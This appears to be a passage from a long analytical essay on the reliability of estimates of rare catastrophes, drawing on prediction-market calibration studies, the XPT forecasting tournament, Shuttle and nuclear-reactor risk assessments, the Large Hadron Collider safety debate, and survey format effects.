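The largest check of such forecasts appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос*, 2026). The forecasts covered ten years and twelve fields, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead. Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. The economist Alex Tabarrok praised this result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

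Calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant news had yet to arrive. Forecasts became more accurate later, but NEWSru.co.il attributes this mainly to better discrimination, meaning that the crowd got better at telling which events would happen. The early calibration is encouraging for long-range forecasting, where information is always scarce. The abstract of *The knowability of the future*, which appears to describe the same research, goes further and suggests that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed".

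The results are less reassuring when split by field. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. These errors partly cancel when one graph combines all the fields. A platform's record on wars is therefore a better guide to the accuracy of its price for a war than its overall record is. On this evidence, that price is more likely to be too high than too low.

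The study's overall result cannot be assumed to hold for a risk of 1 in 1,000. On a graph that runs from 0% to 100%, a group of forecasts at 1% looks perfectly calibrated whether the events happen 0.5% or 2% of the time, because both points lie within one percentage point of the ideal line. Yet the second frequency is four times the first, which matters when estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The contracts also had to resolve within the study's ten years, and a platform can earn an excellent record on elections, prices and ceasefires without having hosted a question about the end of civilisation.

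### Prices that lean towards the middle

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked more closely at how errors vary between fields, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted an equation that relates the log-odds of the price to the log-odds of the event:

log-odds(event) = a + b × log-odds(price)

If prices are perfectly calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope b above 1 means prices sit too close to 50%, so unlikely events are priced too high and likely ones too low. A slope below 1 means prices are too extreme. The intercept a moves all prices in a category up or down together.

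Political prices on Kalshi had slopes above 1 at every time horizon but one, reaching 1.83 for trades between two days and a month before the contract closed. Weather prices in the last hour had a slope of 0.69. Without the intercept, those two slopes would turn prices into the following probabilities.

| Price | Politics, two days to a month ahead | Weather, last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 17.5% | 36% |
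| 10 cents | 1.8% | 18% |
| 5 cents | 0.5% | 12% |

A price of 5 cents would therefore be about ten times the actual probability of a political event but less than half the actual probability of a weather event.

The table stops at 5 cents because Le analysed only prices between 5 and 95 cents. At lower prices, a one-cent change makes a large difference in log-odds. Extending the political slope down to 1 cent would give about 0.02%, but there is no evidence that the line stays straight that far. Kalshi's prices also start at 1 cent, so the market, like the rounder in the earlier example, can't show a risk of 1 in 1,000 even if its traders believe that is the risk.

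The number of trades makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Thousands of people may trade the same contract, and one election can settle dozens of contracts at once. Kalshi's 4.9 million political trades cover only about 850 events. When Le allowed for this, the uncertainty was roughly 50 times as large as if every trade were independent, and about half of the variation in slopes was estimation noise. The tilt in political prices remained after this correction. It also appeared on Polymarket and in most of the ten kinds of political contract that Le examined separately, so one surprising election probably doesn't explain it.

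Larger stakes did not remove the bias. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. On Polymarket, the difference between large and small trades could be due to chance once related trades were grouped together.

### Why do longshots cost too much?

Economists noticed the same pattern at racetracks decades ago and call it the favourite-longshot bias. Bettors pay too much for bets on horses that are unlikely to win and too little for bets on the favourites. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) describes a study by Ali that found this bias in more than 20,000 horse races.

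Longshots win less often than their odds imply. Random error would have the opposite effect, making events given low probabilities happen more often than estimated. Markets also remove much of the random error by combining many people's judgements, so something else must be keeping longshot prices too high.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated what the purchases in 588 million Polymarket trades would have earned if buyers had held their contracts to the end. Purchases below 10 cents would have lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and purchases at 90 cents or more would have gained 0.83 cents. The loss on longshots is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. A few large bets on unlikely events that did happen could have changed the result.

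The answer also depends on how one weights the contracts. Polymarket groups related contracts under a heading, so an election's heading contains a contract for each candidate. Longshots lost 6.3% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every contract equal weight, but gained 4.1% when they gave every heading equal weight. Longshot returns were worse under headings with many contracts and under those where people spent the most on longshots.

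When every contract counts equally, longshots lost money on average even though they paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. An example with two contracts shows how both can be true. One costs 1 cent and has a true probability of 0.5%, so it loses 50% on average. The other costs 8 cents and has a true probability of 9%, so it gains 12.5%. The average probability is a quarter of a point higher than the average price, so the market has underestimated these events when measured in percentage points. But a buyer who spends a dollar on each contract loses about 19% on average, because the price of the rarer event was twice its true probability.

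The bias also varied by subject, so any general rule that crowds exaggerate small chances needs many exceptions. In politics, longshot contracts paid out only 54% as often as their prices implied, so the average dollar spent on them lost 46 cents. In finance, they paid out 28% as often. Sports longshots earned a profit in both main calculations, although the range of uncertainty included a loss each time. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) notes that other researchers have found a reversed bias in baseball and ice hockey betting.

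The usual explanations include bettors misjudging small probabilities, enjoying a gamble with a big prize, and differing in what they know or believe. The third doesn't require anyone to be mistaken, since a price can settle away from traders' average belief when their beliefs differ. Habitual longshot buyers don't seem to bear most of the losses, though one might expect this if a love of gambling were the main cause. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 26.6% of the next month's cheap purchases, but lost about as much per dollar as everyone else. Experienced traders also lost money on longshots.

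Market rules can also keep a price too high after traders have recognised the error. Someone who thinks a 3-cent contract is nearly worthless can pay 97 cents for the opposite side and collect $1 if the event doesn't happen, a profit of 3.1%. If the contract runs for three years, that is about 1% a year, and the trader would do better with a savings account unless the platform pays interest on the stake. The price could therefore stay at 3 cents even if every trader believed the probability was 0.1%.

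Evidence for this explanation is mixed. If it is right, the bias should be larger when traders have longer to wait, and Le found that the average slope on Kalshi rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 with more than a month left. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on longshots were no smaller under the Polymarket headings that let traders bet against several outcomes with less money tied up. The cost of waiting is probably one of several causes. It deserves particular attention for catastrophes because the questions that interest people run for decades.

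A market on human extinction would have a second problem, which would push the price down instead of up. Buyers could never collect if they were right, so the contract would be worth nothing to a self-interested trader, however likely extinction was. Its price would reflect the market's rules, and perhaps some trades made as jokes, rather than the probability of extinction.

Prediction markets do exist for smaller disasters. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The price later fell to 5%, while a Kalshi contract's price implied a 7% chance that the organisation would declare an international public-health emergency over the virus. The bar for such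 an emergency is much lower, and the organisation has declared several over diseases that never became pandemics. A gap of two percentage points therefore looks too small. It is harder to say whether the 5% was too high or the 7% too low, and a single outcome won't show which.

Disasters that need several things to go wrong are roughly comparable to parlays, which are sports bets that pay only if several separate results all occur. A parlay on five independent results with a 50% chance each should cost about 3.1 cents for a $1 payout. Moshrefi found that Kalshi's parlays on different games cost more than the product of the individual prices, and that the excess grew with the number of games. The individual prices were well calibrated at the time, so the error came from pricing the combination.

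High parlay prices do not establish that people overestimate disasters with many steps. Moshrefi attributes the excess to a markup added when the market prices a parlay, so it would reflect a fee more than what people believe. The steps towards a disaster are also rarely independent. A war that disables one safeguard may well disable the next, in which case multiplying the separate probabilities gives a figure that is too low.

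Most measured market errors are modest by the standards of catastrophe estimates. If a contract pays out 54% as often as its price implies, the price is too high by a factor of about two, and even the finance longshots are off by a factor of less than four. If the XPT forecasters had a bias as large as the markets', correcting it would still leave most of their eightfold disagreement about AI-caused extinction.

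### How did the XPT's forecasters do?

The XPT allows a more direct check, because the people who estimated extinction risks also answered questions about the near future. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated progress in AI, based on four questions. Three were about AI scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025.

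| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

A forecaster who gives 2.3% to many events should expect some of them to happen, so the olympiad result alone is weak evidence. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. Each one alone multiplies the odds that the experts' view of AI progress is right, rather than the superforecasters', by 2 to 4. The combined factor is probably much closer to that range than to the roughly 65 it would be if the four were independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

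On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in all of these cases, including the AI questions, where they were more accurate. Their greater accuracy on AI could mean that they understood it better, or only that people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it.

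These results also seem to conflict with the *PNAS* study, in which platforms overestimated the probability of events involving technology, but the questions were different. Questions on trading platforms are often about whether a company will release something by a given date, and such dates slip. The XPT questions were about test scores that rose quickly once developers worked on them. Technology is evidently too broad a category to have one typical error, and extinction caused by AI fits neither kind of question.

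Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual forecasters did not beat either a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. One reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change formula would have an equally good record on nuclear war until one started. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

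This accuracy did not correlate with participants' views on long-run risk, but that is only weak evidence that skill makes no difference. There were only 38 questions, many of them related, and the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by just 0.18 standard deviations. With so little difference in measured skill, even a real connection with long-range judgement would be hard to detect.

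For a later FRI study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance that human action would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect that to happen before 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, before the study came out.

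By the experts' own figures, the estimate that applied in 2025 was 1.5%, five times their headline estimate of 0.3%. They may have judged the danger correctly, but they were wrong about how soon the conditions for it would arrive. They might also have changed the 1.5% if they had known how early a model would pass the test. Some would have concluded that the test measures less of what an attacker needs than they had assumed, and others that their whole picture of AI was out of date. By the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to reject 1.5%, and about 1,000 years to reject 0.3%.

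## How far can a calculated probability of disaster be trusted?

Engineers usually calculate the probability of a reactor meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, which break often enough for engineers to measure the rates. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, can give a figure for an accident that has never happened. Spacecraft and reactors have had enough accidents to allow a rough check of such figures.

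### Multiplying failures

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and adds them where any one failure would be enough. Adding is nearly correct when all the probabilities are small.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 1 time in 10,000, so the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or a flooded basement. Each generator still fails 1 time in 100, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. But they now fail together about 11 times in 10,000,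 and the plant loses all power once in roughly 9,000 years.

Adding a third generator reduces the risk of a total failure by only about 7% if a shared cause can stop all three. An analyst who assumed that the generators fail independently would calculate that the third one made the plant a hundred times safer.

Modern assessments include terms for common causes, but analysts can include only the causes they have thought of. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two late additions. Analysts developed detailed models of fires, which can disable several safety systems at once, only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Around 1990, a French study found that a reactor running at low power or shut down could be about as dangerous as one at full power, and other countries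 then began to model those conditions. Early assessments also overstated some risks, because they used expert estimates of how often accidents begin that turned out to be too high.

### Two Shuttles in 135 flights

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one loss in every 68 flights. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million, compared with 39% on the engineers' figure.

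Management's figure did not come from the flight record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket launches, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

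Officials also treated earlier successes as proof of safety. On a previous flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. By the rule of three, the 24 successful flights before *Challenger*'s last one ruled out only loss rates above about 1 in 8.

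Formal calculations of the Shuttle's risk ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 35, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied NASA's final risk model, built on 30 years of experience, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and barely fell over the first 25 flights. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents, and estimated that a detailed assessment just before the *Challenger* accident would have given about a fifth of the true risk.

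On this account, even the engineers were too optimistic. But a model built after two accidents may overestimate how likely they were. NASA flew 24 times without a loss, which had only a 12% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 12 per flight.

Hamlin also found that the risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents had exposed its main causes, and that it sometimes rose. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris struck the Shuttle and the estimated risk went up by about 80%. A correct estimate can therefore become wrong after an apparently minor change.

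### How many reactors have melted?

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of this kind, calculated that the core of a US reactor would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents worldwide in which cores melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the calculated rate. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the rate over that period was ten times the calculated one.

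If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 everywhere, there would have been a 4% chance of three or more such accidents. This is evidence, though not overwhelming, that the calculated rate was too low. The study also covered only US reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

Other ways of counting produce higher rates. Siu and colleagues collected several that researchers published after Fukushima, including three by Cochran.

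| What the count includes | Damaged reactors | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors, clearer cases only | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Power reactors, including early and disputed cases | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |

All three counts treat Fukushima as three accidents because three cores were damaged. That is reasonable for estimating how many cores are lost per reactor-year. But one earthquake and tsunami caused all three, which are the only accidents in the last row, so treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

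Siu and colleagues also object that worldwide totals combine very different plants. Within the United States alone, calculated rates of core damage vary more than tenfold between plants. This variation is a good reason not to apply the world average to a particular plant, but it doesn't show that the plant's own calculated rate is right.

A calculated rate can depend heavily on the analysts' choices. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average calculated rate of about 1 in 400,000 a year for eleven Japanese reactors and about 1 in 42,000 a year for US reactors of the same generation and general type. Both figures leave out earthquakes and tsunamis. Safety equipment that Japan added after Fukushima might explain a factor of about two of the gap. Japanese analysts also assume lower failure rates for several important components,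 in some cases about ten times lower. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun the models with the same inputs, so they can't say how much each difference contributes. They warn against reading the low figures as direct measures of safety.

Confirming a very low accident rate from operating experience takes a long time. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than one accident per 400,000 reactor-years would take 1.2 million reactor-years without an accident, or 3,000 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

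### When the argument is flawed

A calculation can't include the probability that the calculation itself is wrong. Ord and colleagues correct for this by adding to the calculated risk the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one. In their example, this raises a reported risk of 1 in a billion to about 1 in a million, and 99.9% of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would still leave the total at about 1 in a million. To lower it, the analysts would have to check the argument or find an independent argument for the same conclusion.

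Ord and colleagues used error rates in medicine and scientific publishing to judge how often arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got the drug dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the cases studied. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

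An argument can also fail when the arithmetic is right. The designers of Castle Bravo, a US nuclear test in 1954, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They got 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated from how the Earth loses heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

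These error rates can't go straight into the formula. The statistical errors in the journals were mostly slips of rounding or copying, and few such slips would make a deadly experiment look safe. Someone who counts every slip as a flaw must use a high probability of a flaw and a very low probability of disaster given a flaw. Counting only errors that would overturn the conclusion lowers the first probability and raises the second. Combining the higher value of each would exaggerate the danger.

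Benjamin and colleagues correct for unknown dangers by multiplying the calculated risk. Their guidelines roughly double it for a new system built without much hurry or new technology, and multiply it by up to ten for one built under extreme time pressure with little concern for safety. They multiply because measures against known dangers often reduce unknown ones too. After the *Columbia* accident, for instance, NASA began inspecting Shuttles in orbit for foam damage, which also helped against meteoroid damage.

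The formula of Ord and colleagues adds a risk instead of multiplying the calculated one, and the two methods differ most when the calculated risk is very low. Suppose overlooked dangers add 1 in 10,000 a year to a reactor's risk. A calculated risk of 1 in 20,000 then triples, which is within Benjamin and colleagues' range. But Narukawa and colleagues list a new reactor design with a calculated rate of 1.7 in 100 million. Multiplying that by ten gives about 1 in 6 million, while adding 1 in 10,000 makes the risk nearly 6,000 times the calculated figure. The Shuttle and reactor records can't show which correction is better at that level, because they can be used to check only much higher calculated risks.

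### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, which some critics feared would create a black hole that consumed the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano had answered this fear with several layers of argument:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here.
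- If black holes were both stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which astronomers still observe.

A flaw in one layer therefore isn't enough to make the collider dangerous. Giddings and Mangano's paper gave no probability of disaster, but Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The overall risk can be that low only if the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no record of human reasoning could support such confidence.

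Experts missed a flaw in the safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Physicists had calculated that the risk of it producing "strange matter" that converted the whole planet was below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument relied on the Earth's survival. Any living observer would find that the Earth had survived, however high the risk had been. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower limit on the risk, 1 in a trillion a year.

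Ord and colleagues then asked how improbable a disaster must be for the Large Hadron Collider to count as safe. With 6.5 billion people alive, expected deaths stay below 1,000 only if the probability of disaster is below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for more analysis before the collider was switched on.

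But the risk of disaster given a flaw is itself a guess. If it is 1%, the expected toll is 6,500 deaths, and if it is 1 in a million, the expected toll is less than one. Anyone who wants to stop an experiment can choose a high enough number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this worry under the name "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently terrible imagined disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything.

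Ord and colleagues reply that most imagined disasters cancel out. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems equally likely to do so. They add that even if there is a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of 1 in a billion should still rise to about 1 in 10 million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that rough expert judgements are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It adds that the objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

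The guess can also be less arbitrary than it looks. If a safety argument is worthless, people are left with the probability they would have given without it. For the collider, that probability depends on how plausible it is that physics is strange enough to allow a dangerous black hole, and on which other safety arguments still stand. Physicists would probably put it far below 0.15%, though this too would be a judgment. The formula therefore gives strong reason to reject 10⁻⁴⁰ but only weak support for any particular replacement.

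### Six stages at 50%

People also multiply probabilities without a detailed model. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable, but the method was faulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, pointed out in a critique of the forecast that each probability should be estimated on the assumption that the candidate has passed all the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the fifth. After Trump had passed four of the six, Silver's method still implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%. If the six probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%,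 80%, 90% and 80%, the original estimate would have been 12%. Popularity with voters was a shared cause that affected every stage, like the contaminated fuel in the generator example.

Yudkowsky also noted that the outcome may happen by other routes that skip some of the stages, and that people avoid extreme probabilities. If an event has ten stages that each have a 90% chance, its probability is 35%. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% gets 11%, and can make the result as small as they like by listing more stages.

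Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky used one of Kaufman's own estimates as a bad example. The mathematics is correct if each probability takes the earlier stages into account, as Kaufman's did. Businesses also use the method successfully to predict how many website visitors will become customers. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times and to adjust one's beliefs far enough. Businesses have an advantage because they can count how many people pass each stage, while there are no comparable counts of civilisations passing through the stages of a catastrophe.

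According to David Z. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver later said that the 2% were subjective odds, not the output of a statistical model. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left too few cases to build a model on. Morris doubts that a formal model would have done much better with so little data.

### Extending the curve

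When small disasters are common, an analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to larger ones. The blogger titotal did this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack followed a power law, the fat-tailed pattern behind Taleb's objection to forecasting tournaments. Extended to an attack that kills everyone, the curve gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years.

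titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The data cover about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation extends the line across another seven. Over that distance, changing the slope by just 0.1 changes the answer fivefold. In the data, the slope varied between 1.5 and 3 over time, and a difference that large would change the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. A slight downward bend in the line could also make the probability a thousand times lower. Nor do the attacks in the record tell us much about a future attacker with an engineered virus, who would kill people in a different way.

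Deaths from extreme weather raise the same problem at a smaller scale. King's Global Affairs' *The Deadliest Weather Is the Kind We Have Never Seen* (2026) describes a paper by Matthews and colleagues in *Nature Sustainability*. Cyclone Nargis killed almost 140,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, more than twice as many as the other 675 deadly tropical cyclones of this century combined. The European heatwave of 2003 killed about 70,000, and on the paper's fitted curve, a heat disaster half as likely would kill nearly 300,000.

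For a heat disaster that happens once in 500 years, the most cautious extrapolation gives about 200,000 deaths and the crudest gives tens of millions. Matthews and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. An analyst can at least check these extrapolations against physical limits. Even in the present climate, temperatures in Paris, London and Frankfurt could peak about 10 degrees higher than in 2003, beyond what older people's bodies can typically withstand. About 3 million people over 65 live in those cities, and 15 million in the wider region. A toll of 200,000 is therefore easy to believe, while tens of millions would require many younger victims or a disaster spreading well beyond the region.

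Matthews and colleagues want researchers to start from an outcome, such as a million deaths, and work backwards to the weather and circumstances that could cause it. Fault trees also start from the disaster, but here researchers would look for combinations that nobody has considered, such as a cyclone that arrives during a heatwave too severe for people to evacuate safely. They would keep any physically possible scenario, even if it sounds unreasonable. This could uncover dangers that existing calculations omit, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each one is.

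## How much does the answer depend on the scale on which it is given?

People can express the probability of a disaster as a percentage, as "1 in X" or in words such as "very unlikely". The form shouldn't matter, because 5% and 1 in 20 are the same number. But in a survey that accompanied the XPT, people who switched from one form to another gave answers several hundred thousand times lower.

### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

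The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) put some of the XPT's questions to 912 college graduates, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to Williams, they came largely from the UK and the US. FRI first asked them for percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this made him wonder whether FRI had learned anything by asking the other two groups.

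FRI then went back to the same people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). For each risk, it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Second answer lower by a factor of |
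|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two medians for extinction differ by a factor of 750,000, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 866 (the square root of 750,000) or more.

FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from this survey how much each contributed. Everyone also answered in percentages first, so some may have taken the second request, which came with a list of rare events, as a hint that their first answer was too high.

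One explanation is that asking for percentages raises people's answers. As titotal points out, the percentages people see in everyday life are nearly always between 1 and 100, and hardly anyone writes 0.00001%. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may therefore pick a low number from the familiar range, such as 2% or 5%. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was optimistic and then answered about 15%.

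The other explanation is that the examples pulled answers down. Both of the later medians are close to 1 in 10 million, the rarest of the examples above. FRI repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people chose the rarest one that remained. Karger was unsure how to interpret this. These people might be badly calibrated, or they might be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is very low, in which case their number isn't really an estimate.

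The repeat shows that the examples affected some people, but they may not account for the whole drop. Separating the effect of the examples from that of the format would take at least two more versions of the survey, and commenters under FRI's announcement suggested both. One version would write the same examples as percentages, with death by lightning as 0.0003%. The other would keep "1 in X" but use only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five or dying in a car accident (a 1 in 100 lifetime chance). One commenter expected the rare examples to matter more than the format and offered a small bet on it.

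The second set of answers is not clearly more accurate than the first, even though people gave it after seeing real probabilities. The XPT's superforecasters and experts both put the risk of extinction from natural causes alone at 0.004% by 2100, or 1 in 25,000. The public's second figure, 1 in 15 million for all causes together, is 600 times lower. It is also tiny compared with risks that people rarely worry about. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) put an American's yearly chance of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million. If the 1 in 15 million is spread evenly up to 2100, an American is about 150 times as likely to die in a flood in a given year as in human extinction.

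But the relative size of the two risks barely changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. People may therefore have a fairly stable sense of how one danger compares with another, even if they have little idea of how large either is. That would help a government divide a fixed budget among several dangers, but not decide how large the budget should be.

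FRI's results do not show how superforecasters or experts would respond to the second format. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Both groups' low median estimates for natural causes somewhat support this.

Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose the second format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, both much less than it lowered the public's. The superforecasters' median for extinction would fall from 1% to 0.001% and the experts' from 6% to 0.0006%, so the experts would now be less worried than the superforecasters. FRI had not tried the format on either group when Karger gave the interview in September 2024,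 although *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* had listed better ways of eliciting small probabilities among FRI's research aims.

### What does rounding throw away?

A coarse scale can lose part of what people know, even if it doesn't change their judgements. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) measured this loss using 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made between 2011 and 2013 in Tetlock's research programme. The forecasts covered 288 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date.

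Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and replaced each numerical forecast with the midpoint of its bin, as if the forecaster had used a vaguer expression. With two bins, for example, a forecast of 10% becomes 25%. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which intelligence analysts use for anything they think is probably true. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official list of terms that US intelligence agencies adopted in 2007. For each question, they compared the average Brier score before and after rounding. Because forecasts on the same question are related, they treated each question as a single piece of evidence.

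| Number of bins | What they imitate | Average worsening of the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge", "we assess" | 29% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | More than 10% |
| 7 | Official terms for probability | About 1% to 2% |

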